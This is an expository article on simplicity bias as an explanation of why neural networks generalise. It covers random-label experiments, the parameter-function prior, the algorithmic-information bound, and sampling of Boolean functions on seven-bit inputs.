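# Simplicity bias as an explanation of why neural networks generalise, on finite and on continuous inputs

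## The claim and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the network's error on small batches of examples with known answers. A trained network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also gives right answers on inputs outside its training set. Simplicity bias is one proposed explanation of why networks generalise. It starts from untrained networks, whose random weights produce simple rules far more often than picking evenly from all possible rules would. Some researchers hold that this bias persists through training and is the main reason trained networks generalise.

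### The random-label puzzle

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the need for such an explanation hard to ignore. They replaced the label of every training image in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Then they trained several ordinary image classifiers on the result, with all the training settings unchanged. One of these, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but it classified 85.75% of the new ones correctly.

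Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

Classical learning theory explains good generalisation by the limits on what a model can express. If a model can express only a few functions relative to the number of examples, a good fit is unlikely to be an accident and should hold up on new data. A network that can fit any labels at all is not limited in this way. Training it with SGD doesn't restrict it to a small set of functions either. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a training method with that restriction should have failed to fit the random labels, but SGD fitted them. The classical theorems remain true, but their conditions don't hold here.

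The standard precautions against overfitting don't fully explain why networks generalise either. When Zhang and colleagues trained the small Inception network on the true labels without random cropping of the images or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), its test accuracy fell by only about three percentage points.

Later work has measured how much networks can memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, store between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per weight, for a different family of transformers trained on random labels. The capacity per weight evidently depends on the set-up, but in both papers the total capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

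The puzzle also arises outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces harmless overfitting in simple linear models, and argues that a very flexible model can generalise if it has a soft preference for some solutions over others. That still leaves open which preference a neural network has and where it comes from.

### Functions, domains and the prior

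An input domain is the set of inputs under consideration. It may be finite, such as all strings of seven bits, or uncountable, such as all points on a sphere. A function here is the complete input-output behaviour of a network on a stated domain. Two networks with different weights compute the same function if they agree on every input in the domain, even if they disagree outside it.

The full domain of possible photographs is too large to work with, so researchers often compare networks on a chosen set of images. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) fixed one list of training images and one list of test images, and treated two networks as equal when they gave the same answers on both lists. A labelling is a record of a classifier's outputs on chosen inputs from a larger domain. It is coarser than the function on all possible images, because two networks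 with the same labelling can still differ on other images.

The clearest case is Boolean functions, which give 0 or 1 for every string of n bits. There are 2^n such strings, and the output for each can be chosen independently, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. That is 16 functions for two bits, more than four billion for five, and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, for seven. If we list the inputs in a fixed order, each function becomes a string of 2^n output bits, and we can ask how complex that string is.

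Suppose a training set gives the outputs for 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings. Each of the other 64 outputs can still be 0 or 1, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training set perfectly. On any one of the unseen strings, exactly half of those functions give the right answer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that a learner choosing uniformly among them would therefore do no better than chance on these strings. A network that can compute nearly all of these functions, yet predicts well, must reach some of them much more often than others.

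Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a possible source of the unevenness in the parameter-function map. This map takes a setting of the weights to the function the network computes. On a finite domain it is many-to-one, because a continuum of weight settings maps to a finite number of functions, and these functions need not take up equal shares of the weight space.

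The size of a function's share is its prior, P(f): the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. In symbols,

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for all the weights together, p(θ) is the distribution from which one draws them, M is the parameter-function map, and the bracket counts 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 if they do not. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a probability assigned before any data arrive. Here it depends on the architecture, on the distribution of the weights, and on the domain over which one tells functions apart.

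### An exact example with two inputs

A threshold unit, or perceptron, with two inputs is a network small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks add a constant before the threshold, called a bias term (unrelated to simplicity bias), but this unit has none. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and its weights, w₁ and w₂, are drawn independently from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero.

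On the input 00 the sum is zero, so the output is always 0. On 10 the output is 1 exactly when w₁ is positive, on 01 when w₂ is positive, and on 11 when w₁ + w₂ is positive. If the two weights have the same sign, that sign determines all three of these outputs. If the signs differ, the output on 11 depends on which weight has the larger absolute value. Each of the four sign combinations has probability 1/4, and by symmetry either weight is equally likely to be larger in absolute value, so each of the two mixed-sign combinations splits into two cases of probability 1/8.

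| Function | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Condition on the weights | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 0000 | both negative | 1/4 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0111 | both positive | 1/4 |
| x₁ | 0011 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 |
| x₁ AND NOT x₂ | 0010 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ | 0101 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ AND NOT x₁ | 0100 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 |

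Six of the sixteen functions share all the probability. Eight of the other ten output 1 on the input 00, which this unit cannot do. The remaining two are AND and XOR (true when exactly one input is 1). AND would need two weights that have a positive sum although neither is positive, and XOR would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive.

A theorem in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) confirms the arithmetic. It covers a threshold unit with n inputs and no bias term, whose weights come from any distribution that stays the same when the sign of a weight is flipped. The number of input combinations on which such a unit outputs 1 takes each whole-number value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with probability 2^−n. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then chooses their signs, and each of the 2^n sign choices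 gives a different count. For two inputs, each count from 0 to 3 therefore has probability 1/4. In the table, one function has no 1s, two functions have a single 1, two have two, and OR has three, and the probabilities in each group add up to 1/4.

The bias described by the theorem is stronger with more inputs. The constant function 0 is the only function that never outputs 1, so its prior probability is 2^−n for n inputs. For seven inputs that is 1/128, whereas a uniform prior over all 2^128 Boolean functions would give it about 3 × 10^−39.

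The two-input table shows an uneven prior, but not clearly a preference for simplicity. The function x₁ copies an input and needs no logical connective, yet it is half as likely as OR, which needs one. AND has as short a formula as OR but never occurs. A simple function can therefore have a low or zero prior probability. Output strings of four bits are also too short for any complexity measure to distinguish between functions well, so evidence for a simplicity preference has to come from larger domains.

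### The three links

The explanation of generalisation by simplicity bias joins three separate claims:

1. Random weights favour simple functions. The functions with a high prior are simple ones.
2. Training picks functions roughly in proportion to the prior. Among the functions that fit the training set, SGD arrives at each about as often as random draws of the weights would.
3. Real targets are simple in the same sense. The rules that people want networks to learn are of the kind that the prior favours.

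The threshold unit shows how these terms fit together. Suppose the training set gives output 1 for inputs 10 and 11. Of the functions the unit can compute, only OR and x₁ fit both examples. Their priors are 1/4 and 1/8, so randomly drawn weights fit both with probability 3/8, which is the marginal likelihood, P(U). If we repeatedly draw random weights and keep only those that fit, each remaining function's share is its prior divided by P(U), which is 2/3 for OR and 1/3 for x₁. A learner that drew evenly from all sixteen Boolean functions would be left with four candidates at 1/4 each.

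The two surviving rules disagree only on the input 01, where OR gives 1 and x₁ gives 0. The prior favours OR, so the learner predicts 1 on that input two times in three, which is right if the true rule is OR and wrong if it is x₁. These odds are for a learner that draws its weights at random. SGD does not choose weights this way, and whether it ends up with similar odds has to be tested by experiment.

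The claim about random weights needs a measure of simplicity. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which reflects how much a string can be compressed by reusing its earlier parts. Using such measures, Valle Pérez and colleagues found a strong bias towards simple functions when they sampled networks with random weights, taking all seven-bit strings as inputs.

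They explicitly assumed that, during training, SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", where the zero-error region is the set of all weight settings that fit the training set. In 2020 Mingard and colleagues tested this idea on several small image and text tasks and found that the probability of a function under SGD closely tracked its probability under random sampling. *Deep lifts* (2026), a paper on random sampling, interprets the experiments so far as showing that the prior captures a significant part of what SGD favours. This claim is weaker than the original assumption, and the question is still open. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) says that recent tests produced opposite results partly because they used training sets of very different sizes.

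The usual argument for expecting real targets to be simple is that the world is structured and structured rules have short descriptions. Some such assumption is needed because, averaged over every possible target, all learners predict equally badly on unseen inputs, so a preference for simple functions can help only on suitable targets. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their own network generalised poorly on complex targets. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, and they think the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about the data.

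Any one of the three claims could be false while the other two are true. The prior might favour simple functions but SGD might override that bias, or SGD might preserve it but the target functions might be complex. The claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. For the prior, it comes largely from sampling random networks on finite domains and recording which functions they compute. Yang and Salman (2019) noted in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that this measurement depends on the domain being finite and cannot be applied to inputs from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution, where there are uncountably many possible inputs.

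## The bound from algorithmic information theory

Algorithmic information theory provides the main theoretical reason to expect random weights to be biased towards simple functions. It measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. One of its central results links program length to probability, and a weaker version applies to neural networks.

### Kolmogorov complexity

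Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. K varies widely among the 128-bit output strings of seven-bit Boolean functions. A short program can print 128 zeros, but a string produced by 128 coin flips usually has no pattern to exploit, so its program has to contain more or less the whole string.

Most strings, like a typical sequence of coin flips, have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 strings of 128 bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

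K depends on the programming language, but the values of K(x) in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is negligible for very long strings but may not be for 128 bits, and Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that on finite data one could pick a language to suit any notion of simplicity. K is also uncomputable, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing which shorter programs ever stop, and no general method can decide that.

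### From high probability to a short program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff studied what happens when a general-purpose computer runs random bits as its program. If no valid program is the beginning of another, each program of l bits has probability 2^−l. The shortest program that prints x has length K(x), so the computer prints x with probability at least 2^−K(x). Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the other programs for x together raise this probability by at most a constant factor. This result is the coding theorem, and it means that the computer prints simple outputs exponentially more often than complex ones.

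An ordinary neural network runs for a fixed number of steps and always stops, so it is not a general-purpose computer. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, showed that the theorem's upper bound still holds for maps with this limitation, where a map is any fixed rule that takes inputs to outputs. In the parameter-function map, the inputs are settings of the weights and the outputs are whole functions.

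The argument shows that a probable output can be produced by a short program. The two-input threshold unit from the previous section is small enough to show every step. With random weights, it computes constant 0 and OR with probability 1/4 each, and four other functions with probability 1/8 each.

1. Go through every setting of the weights, rounded to some precision, and work out which function each setting computes. The tally gives P(f) for every function.
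2. Give each function a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. Constant 0 and OR can have the words 00 and 01, and the other four can have 100, 101, 110 and 111. No word is the beginning of another, so there is no ambiguity about where a word ends. The length of each word is exactly −log₂ P(f), which is two bits for a probability of 1/4 and three for 1/8.
3. Write a program that contains a description of the map and a single code word. When it runs, it repeats the first two steps, looks up the word and prints the matching function.

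For any list of probabilities there is a code in which the word for f is at most two bits longer than −log₂ P(f). The program's length is therefore about −log₂ P(f) plus the length of the map's description. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, so it cannot be much greater than that:

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + (bits needed to describe the map) + constant.

Solving for the probability gives

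P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + (bits needed to describe the map) + constant).

The program would be too slow to run in practice, because a network with 2000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^64,000 possible settings and the program would have to try them all. This does not affect the proof, because K measures a program's length, not its running time.

However, the bound weakens as the map's description gets longer. A table of 128 coin flips has a K of about 128 bits. If the description and the constant came to 50 bits together, no such table could have a probability above about 2^−78. If they came to 128 bits or more, the inequality would allow any probability.

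### The usable formula

Since K is not computable and the constants are unknown, Dingle and colleagues replaced K(x) with a computable approximation K̃(x), such as LZ complexity, and let two numbers absorb everything else:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

Valle Pérez and colleagues write +b in place of −b, which makes no difference because b can have either sign. Dingle and colleagues derived the inequality with the true K, but they call this formula an ansatz, an assumption to be judged by its results.

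On a plot of log-probability against complexity, the bound is a straight line; a sets how steeply it falls, and b shifts it up or down. To estimate a, Dingle and colleagues divide log₂ N_O by the largest value of K̃, where N_O is the number of possible outputs. This makes the bound for the most complex output about 1/N_O, the average probability of an output. Suppose a network can compute all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits, and the most complex of them scores 160 on the chosen measure. Then a is 128/160, or 0.8, and scoring 20 points higher lowers a function's bound by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000. The default value of b is zero, but a small sample of outputs usually gives a better one.

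Dingle and colleagues tested the formula on several systems unrelated to neural networks. One was the folding of RNA, a chain molecule that bonds to itself in patterns set by its sequence. For sequences of 55 letters, they calculated a = 0.32 using only estimates of the number of possible folds and their maximum complexity, and took b = 3.2 from sampled data. The resulting line closely followed the upper edge of the measured probabilities. In a model of financial trading, a was 0.60 and b was −4.38, and the slope again fitted well.

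### Five conditions, applied to a network

The formula is meant for maps that meet five conditions, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked these for neural networks in an appendix.

The map must be simple, meaning that its description is much shorter than that of a typical output. To compute a network's map, one reads a list of weights, places them in the architecture and evaluates the network on every input. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the length of these instructions grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of input bits. A typical Boolean function needs its whole table of 2^n bits. Their appendix gives 2^(2^n) bits, but that is the number of functions, and specifying one of them takes only the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is 2^n bits.

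The slip does not change the conclusion for large n. It matters more for seven inputs, because the instructions have to be much shorter than 128 bits, and a program that sets up and evaluates a network could easily be longer than that. The proven inequality may therefore set no limit on networks of this size. If the formula still fits them, that is an empirical finding, and Mingard and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that theory does not yet fully explain why it works on small systems.

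Dingle and colleagues also built a map that fails this condition. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of −1 and +1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and turned each resulting number into 0 or 1 according to its sign. The map was strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs mapping to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. But the probability of an output did not correlate with its complexity, because the matrix's random entries determined which outputs were common. They then built matrices in which each row was the previous row shifted by one place. With these, simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple.

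The matrix map looks like a layer of a neural network, but its random numbers are part of the map itself, so they make its description long. In the parameter-function map, the random weights are the input, and only the architecture counts towards the map's description.

The next requirement is redundancy, which means there must be far more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can collect many more inputs than others. A network with 2^64,000 weight settings (the inputs) and at most 2^128 functions (the outputs) easily meets this requirement. The set of outputs must also be large. A network that can compute most seven-bit functions meets this condition, but the two-input threshold unit, with its six functions, does not. In RNA, Dingle and colleagues found that simplicity bias was much less clear for sequences of about ten letters than for longer ones.

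The map also has to be nonlinear, because a linear map cannot be biased towards any of the outputs it produces. If a map on bit strings is linear under addition modulo 2, two inputs give the same output exactly when the map sends their difference to zero, so every output that occurs comes from the same number of inputs. Networks meet the nonlinearity requirement because the weights of successive layers multiply one another and the units cut off or threshold the results.

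Finally, the map must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which look patternless but come from a short program. Such strings have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a compression method finds no pattern in them and gives them a high complexity score, so a map that often produced them would appear to break the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe this condition as perhaps the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report that they found no function with both high probability and high LZ complexity. This is reassuring, but the formula also predicts it, so it is not an independent check.

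Even with these conditions, nobody has fully worked out which maps show simplicity bias. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* still describes the question as open.

### A ceiling without a floor

The bound does not prove that a map is biased. Suppose a network computed each of the 2^128 functions with the same probability, 2^−128. There would be no bias, yet every function would satisfy the bound, which falls to about 2^−128 only for the most complex functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept this. They claim that if a network is biased, the bias will follow the formula.

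Mingard and colleagues established the simplicity bias separately for the threshold unit without a bias term. They proved that the number of 1s in the output table of a seven-input unit is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 127. A table with very few 1s has a fairly short logical formula, since the formula can list the inputs that give 1, and the same is true of a table with very few 0s. With probability 13/128, or about 10%, the table has at most six 1s or at most six 0s, and so has a formula with fewer than 84 connectives. A Boolean function chosen uniformly at random would have a table this lopsided with probability about 3 × 10^−29.

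The bound also limits probability only from above, so a simple function can be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives an example from RNA. Two folds of a 15-letter sequence have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer fold contains several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats the presence of many simple but improbable outputs as a sign of simplicity bias.

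Copying a string of bits is a good example for neural networks. The rule that each output bit equals the corresponding input bit takes one line of code, however long the string. In a fully connected network, every unit receives signals from all the units in the previous layer. The weights leading into the output units are drawn independently from the same distribution, so exchanging two output units leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Copying is therefore exactly as probable as any fixed reordering of the bits. There are about 2.6 × 10^35 ways to reorder 32 bits, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so random weights copy a 32-bit string with a probability below 4 × 10^−36.

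Training does not reliably make up for this. If all the training examples are odd numbers in binary, their last bit is always 1. An output unit that always gives 1 fits these examples perfectly but gets the last bit of every even number wrong. The other output units may learn to copy their input bits, but nothing in a fully connected network transfers what they learn to the last unit.

Functions with a single output can have the same problem. Recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, means comparing the first bit with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. A fully connected network with random weights is equally likely to compute the corresponding rule for any other pairing of the bits. There are about 1.9 × 10^17 ways to pair up 32 bits, so the probability of the palindrome rule is below 6 × 10^−18.

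Random draws seldom produce any of these functions. In the 2019 paper, Dingle and colleagues show that the outputs lying at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a total probability of at most 2^−Δ times a constant. They estimated this constant at roughly 10 to 100 for the maps they measured, so outputs ten or more bits below the ceiling could make up at most about 1% to 10% of a random sample. They also explain that an output Δ bits below the ceiling can arise only from inputs that are themselves compressible by about Δ bits. In a network those inputs are weight settings, so a simple but rare function needs weights that themselves follow a pattern. Copying is an example, since the weights have to connect every output to its own input.

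The coding theorem does give a lower bound on the probability of x, because a general-purpose computer can run any program, including the shortest one that outputs x. Some networks can also run any program if they apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited memory. Musat studied a looped transformer of this kind, with weights of fixed precision. The smallest total weight size it needs to compute a function f, measured for instance by the sum of the absolute weights, grows in proportion to K(f)/log₂ K(f). The network with the smallest total weight size therefore corresponds closely to the shortest program.

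This result does not extend easily to random weights. Musat let the network grow while drawing every weight independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. If it grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare, though Musat leaves open whether the prior might still favour short programs in some other way. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) considers the related conjecture that learning with a network's prior is nearly as good as learning with a prior over programs, and thinks it is likely false for arbitrary architectures.

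### Is the argument too general?

Very little in the coding argument is specific to neural networks. Every probability distribution has a code that assigns short codewords to probable outcomes, and if the distribution is easy to describe, those outcomes have short programs. The argument therefore seems to apply to almost any learning method with adjustable parameters, and so seems unable to explain why neural networks in particular generalise. Bushnaq notes that a family of polynomials would satisfy the definition of a neural network in his version of the argument.

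The conditions provide a partial answer because they require a method to have many more parameter settings than functions, a simple map between them, and some bias to begin with. A learner that stores a separate output bit for each of the 128 seven-bit strings fails the first condition, since it has exactly one setting per function. If its bits are random, all 2^128 functions are equally likely, and it has no basis for predicting an output it has not seen. Spare parameters can give a model the redundancy that this learner lacks, which may help explain why very large models need not overfit.

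This answer shows that the argument has some content, but not that it is specific to neural networks. The argument applies in the same way to a fully connected network and to a convolutional one, which scans an image with the same small filter at every position, although the two have different biases. As Mingard and colleagues observe, the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may not capture differences between architectures that matter in practice. The bound can make a preference for simple functions unsurprising, but it cannot show how strong that preference is in a given network or why one architecture predicts better than another.

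### Where discreteness enters

The proof relies on listing the possible weight settings, whereas theorists usually treat weights as continuous. This difference is easy to reconcile because computers store weights with a limited number of digits, and rounding them much further seems to do little harm. Dingle and colleagues tested this in 2019 on a threshold unit with seven inputs and a bias term. They allowed each of its eight parameters only eight values and tried all 2^24, or about 17 million, combinations. The relation between probability and complexity was similar to the one for Gaussian weights, except for a slight change in the shape of the upper edge.

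Each output of the map is a whole function and needs a code word of about −log₂ P(f) bits, which is finite only if P(f) is greater than zero. Finite code words can also label only countably many functions. This causes no difficulty for yes-or-no answers on a finite input domain, where there are only finitely many functions. On an uncountable domain such as a sphere, there can be uncountably many functions, and rounding the weights does not by itself determine a useful way of grouping them.

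Bushnaq avoids the problem by requiring two functions to be only approximately equal. His networks have real-valued weights and inputs, and they output probabilities for two labels. For a chosen network, he takes the set of all weight settings whose log-probabilities are within a tolerance ε of that network's on every input. The share of weight space this set occupies replaces P(f), and −log₂ of that share replaces the code length. From this he derives a bound on the prediction errors of an idealised Bayesian learner that starts with all weight settings equally likely and updates on each example. The bound depends on ε, and it does not by itself establish that a network with a large share of weight space computes something with a short program. Bushnaq conjectures such a connection but does not prove it.

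## Counting functions on Boolean inputs

There are only 128 seven-bit strings, so one can sample the prior over functions on them directly. One draws random weights many times, records the network's output bits for all 128 strings each time, and counts how often each 128-bit output string appears.

### The seven-bit experiment

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a fully connected network that had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output. The hidden units were ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A threshold turned the output into 0 or 1. In the largest run, they drew the weights ten billion times. The results hardly changed when they tried other Gaussian and uniform weight distributions in runs of ten million draws.

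The absence of complex functions from the sample would mean little if the network could not compute them. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions. Mingard and colleagues (2019) later proved that a certain layer width is enough to express every Boolean function. For seven inputs and two hidden layers, that width is 40.

If all these functions were equally probable, the chance of seeing even one of them twice in ten billion draws would be about 10^−19. In fact some functions came up again and again. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency and found that the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

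P(r) = 1 / (r ln N),

where r is the rank and N = 2^128 is the number of functions. The formula has no adjustable parameters. The factor ln N is there because the sum of 1/r over all N ranks is close to ln N, so the probabilities add up to about 1.

Since ln 2^128 is about 88.7, the formula gives the top-ranked function a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1%, compared with 3 × 10^−39 under a uniform prior. The lowest-ranked function gets about 3 × 10^−41, so the probabilities span roughly 39 orders of magnitude. Only about one function in 89 has an above-average probability.

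### How far the count reaches

Most of that range is extrapolation. Ten billion draws will usually miss a function whose probability is well below 10^−10, and the formula reaches that value at a rank of about 100 million. The experiment therefore covers about eight of the 39 orders of magnitude. By the same formula, nearly four draws in five land on functions expected to appear less than once in the sample. A function that appears once gets an estimated frequency of one in ten billion, however rare it is, so Valle Pérez and colleagues usually left such functions out of their plots.

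Some evidence suggests that the pattern continues beyond the ranks visible in the sample. The height of the fitted line depends on the total number of functions, nearly all of which the sample missed, so if the law broke down soon after those ranks, the height would be right only by coincidence. The threshold unit with seven inputs and a bias term allows a more direct check, because the number of functions it can compute is known. Mingard and colleagues fitted a power law to its sampled frequencies and extended it until the probabilities added up to 1. This predicted 7.63 billion functions, 91% of the true number.

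The two ends of the ranking are less regular. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Mingard (2025), repeated the ranking for several kinds of network and dataset, using the labellings of short lists of inputs. Twenty inputs have only about a million labellings, few enough to sample nearly all of them. Zipf's law held over most of the range, but the few most probable labellings depended on the architecture and the data, and the probabilities of the least probable labellings fell faster than the law predicts. The 1.1% is therefore the fitted line's value for the top function, not a measurement.

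A Zipf curve also doesn't show which functions are probable. It would look the same if the most complicated functions ranked highest. Mingard gives the example of a random model in which the outputs at any two different inputs are equally correlated. With enough inputs, its prior follows Zipf's law, but the prior contains no information about how the inputs relate to one another, so it doesn't help with learning. To find a preference for simplicity, one has to measure the complexity of the functions.

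### Scoring a string of outputs

The main measure in the experiment was LZ complexity. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch that has not already occurred earlier in the string, where the earlier occurrence may overlap the new word. Whatever is left at the end counts as a word too. A repetitive string needs few words. For a string x of length L, let W(x) be the number of words. The score is

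K_LZ(x) = log₂ L × [W(x) + W(x reversed)] / 2,

except that a string of all 0s or all 1s simply scores log₂ L.

One function of three bits copies the last bit, so its output is x₃. If we list the inputs in numerical order, from 000 to 111, the outputs are 01010101. The first word is 0 and the second is 1. In the remaining 010101, each bit repeats the one two places before it, so all six bits form a single word. The string therefore has three words, and so does its reverse. Since log₂ 8 is 3, the score is 3 × 3 = 9.

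The score depends on the order in which we list the inputs, which is not a property of the function. If we list them as 000, 010, 001, 100, 011, 101, 111, 110, the same function gives 00101110, which splits into 0, 01, 011 and 10. The reversed string also has four words, so the score rises to 12. With 128 inputs in a scrambled order, even the copying rule would give a string that looks patternless. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order throughout. They argue that any order with a short description has a negligible effect, since it adds little information.

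They also tried several other measures. One was the entropy of the output string, which depends only on the share p of 1s and equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 for a constant function and 1 when half the outputs are 1s. Another was the number of operations in a small logical formula for the function, written as an OR of ANDs. Two more measured sensitivity, meaning how readily the output changes when one or two input bits change. Four functions of three bits show how such measures can differ:

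| Function | Outputs | LZ score | Entropy | Connectives in the shortest OR of ANDs | Share of one-bit changes that alter the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 00000000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | 00000001 | 7.5 | 0.54 | 2 | 1/4 |
| x₃ | 01010101 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| parity | 01101001 | 15 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Parity is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. It has the same entropy as a function that copies one input bit, but the two differ on every other measure in the table. Parity can be described briefly in words but needs a long formula of this kind.

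In a sample of 100 million draws, all the functions with high probability had low LZ complexity, and the upper edge of the plot roughly followed the straight line that the formula from algorithmic information theory predicts. Plots with the other complexity measures looked similar, so the result doesn't depend on the details of LZ complexity. However, the measures are correlated, so they are not independent tests.

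Each simple function is more probable than each complex one, but there are fewer simple functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability of about 2^−K, a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. Mingard's thesis reports such a nearly flat distribution for a seven-bit network with a different activation function, whose prior resembled that of the ReLU network. A function chosen uniformly from all functions, by contrast, almost always has close to the maximum complexity. The same arithmetic may also explain Zipf's law, since a function with probability 2^−K has about 2^K functions ranked ahead of it, which makes its probability times its rank roughly constant.

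### Training on simple and complex targets

Valle Pérez and colleagues next trained the network on part of the 128 strings and tested its predictions on the rest. Plain SGD often failed to fit all the training examples, so they used a variant that more often picks the examples on which the network has recently done worst. For each target function, they averaged the results over 500 combinations of starting weights and training sets.

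The network's error on unseen strings rose with the LZ complexity of the target. On simple targets, the network did much better than an unbiased learner, which picks with equal probability from all functions that fit the training examples. But it did no better than that learner on random targets, and sometimes did worse.

The choice of targets somewhat weakens this evidence. Apart from the truly random ones, the targets came from randomly drawn weights for the same network, so functions with a high prior were more likely to become targets. The network still did well on some of these targets that had the maximum LZ score. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that the network's bias reflects a finer notion of simplicity than LZ complexity does. But such functions may be easy for this network mainly because its random weights produce them fairly often. Separating the two explanations requires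 functions that are simple by an outside standard but rare under the prior, and parity is the usual choice.

### Lopsided outputs

Sampling can show that a prior is biased without explaining why. For the threshold unit with no bias term, Mingard and colleagues explain the bias by proving that all counts of 1s are equally likely. The key step in their proof is an exact formula for the count. The number of inputs with output 1 equals the number of subsets of the weights whose absolute values add up to less than the sum of the positive weights.

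For example, suppose the two-input unit has a w₁ of size 1 and a w₂ of size 2, so the subset sums are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If both weights are positive, they total 3, which is larger than three of the sums, and the unit computes OR, which has three 1s. If only w₂ is positive, the total is 2 and the unit copies x₂, which has two 1s. If only w₁ is positive, the total is 1 and the function has a single 1. If neither is positive, the total is 0 and the output is always 0. These four sign choices are equally likely, and each gives a different number of 1s.

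The bias towards particular functions arises because more functions share some counts than others. With seven inputs, the only function with no 1s gets the whole 1/128, while the seven functions with a single 1 get 1/896 each on average. Counts near the middle of the range are shared by many more functions. Even with five inputs, the unit can compute 370 functions with sixteen 1s, and their combined probability is only 1/32.

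Many simple functions have truth tables with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and the theorem does not rank functions that have the same number of 1s. With five inputs and uniformly distributed weights, the unit copies its last input with probability 1/3840, about three times the average for functions with sixteen 1s. With Gaussian weights the factor is about ten. So there is a further bias towards simple functions, but its strength depends on the weight distribution, which does not affect the theorem.

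Adding hidden layers of ReLUs makes lopsided outputs more likely. Mingard and colleagues proved that, with infinitely wide layers, each extra layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged, for any set of inputs. The proof requires the network to have either no bias terms or bias terms with large enough variance; with smaller variance, the result holds only after enough layers. At finite width, Valle Pérez and colleagues saw a similar trend in LZ complexity beyond two hidden layers, where the distribution shifted towards lower complexity. Going from a single threshold unit to two hidden layers had brought in more complex functions, because the larger network could express more.

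Simplicity bias can be too strong. As layers are added, the two constant functions become more probable, and in the limit each has probability one half. Such a network would be a poor starting point for learning any other function.

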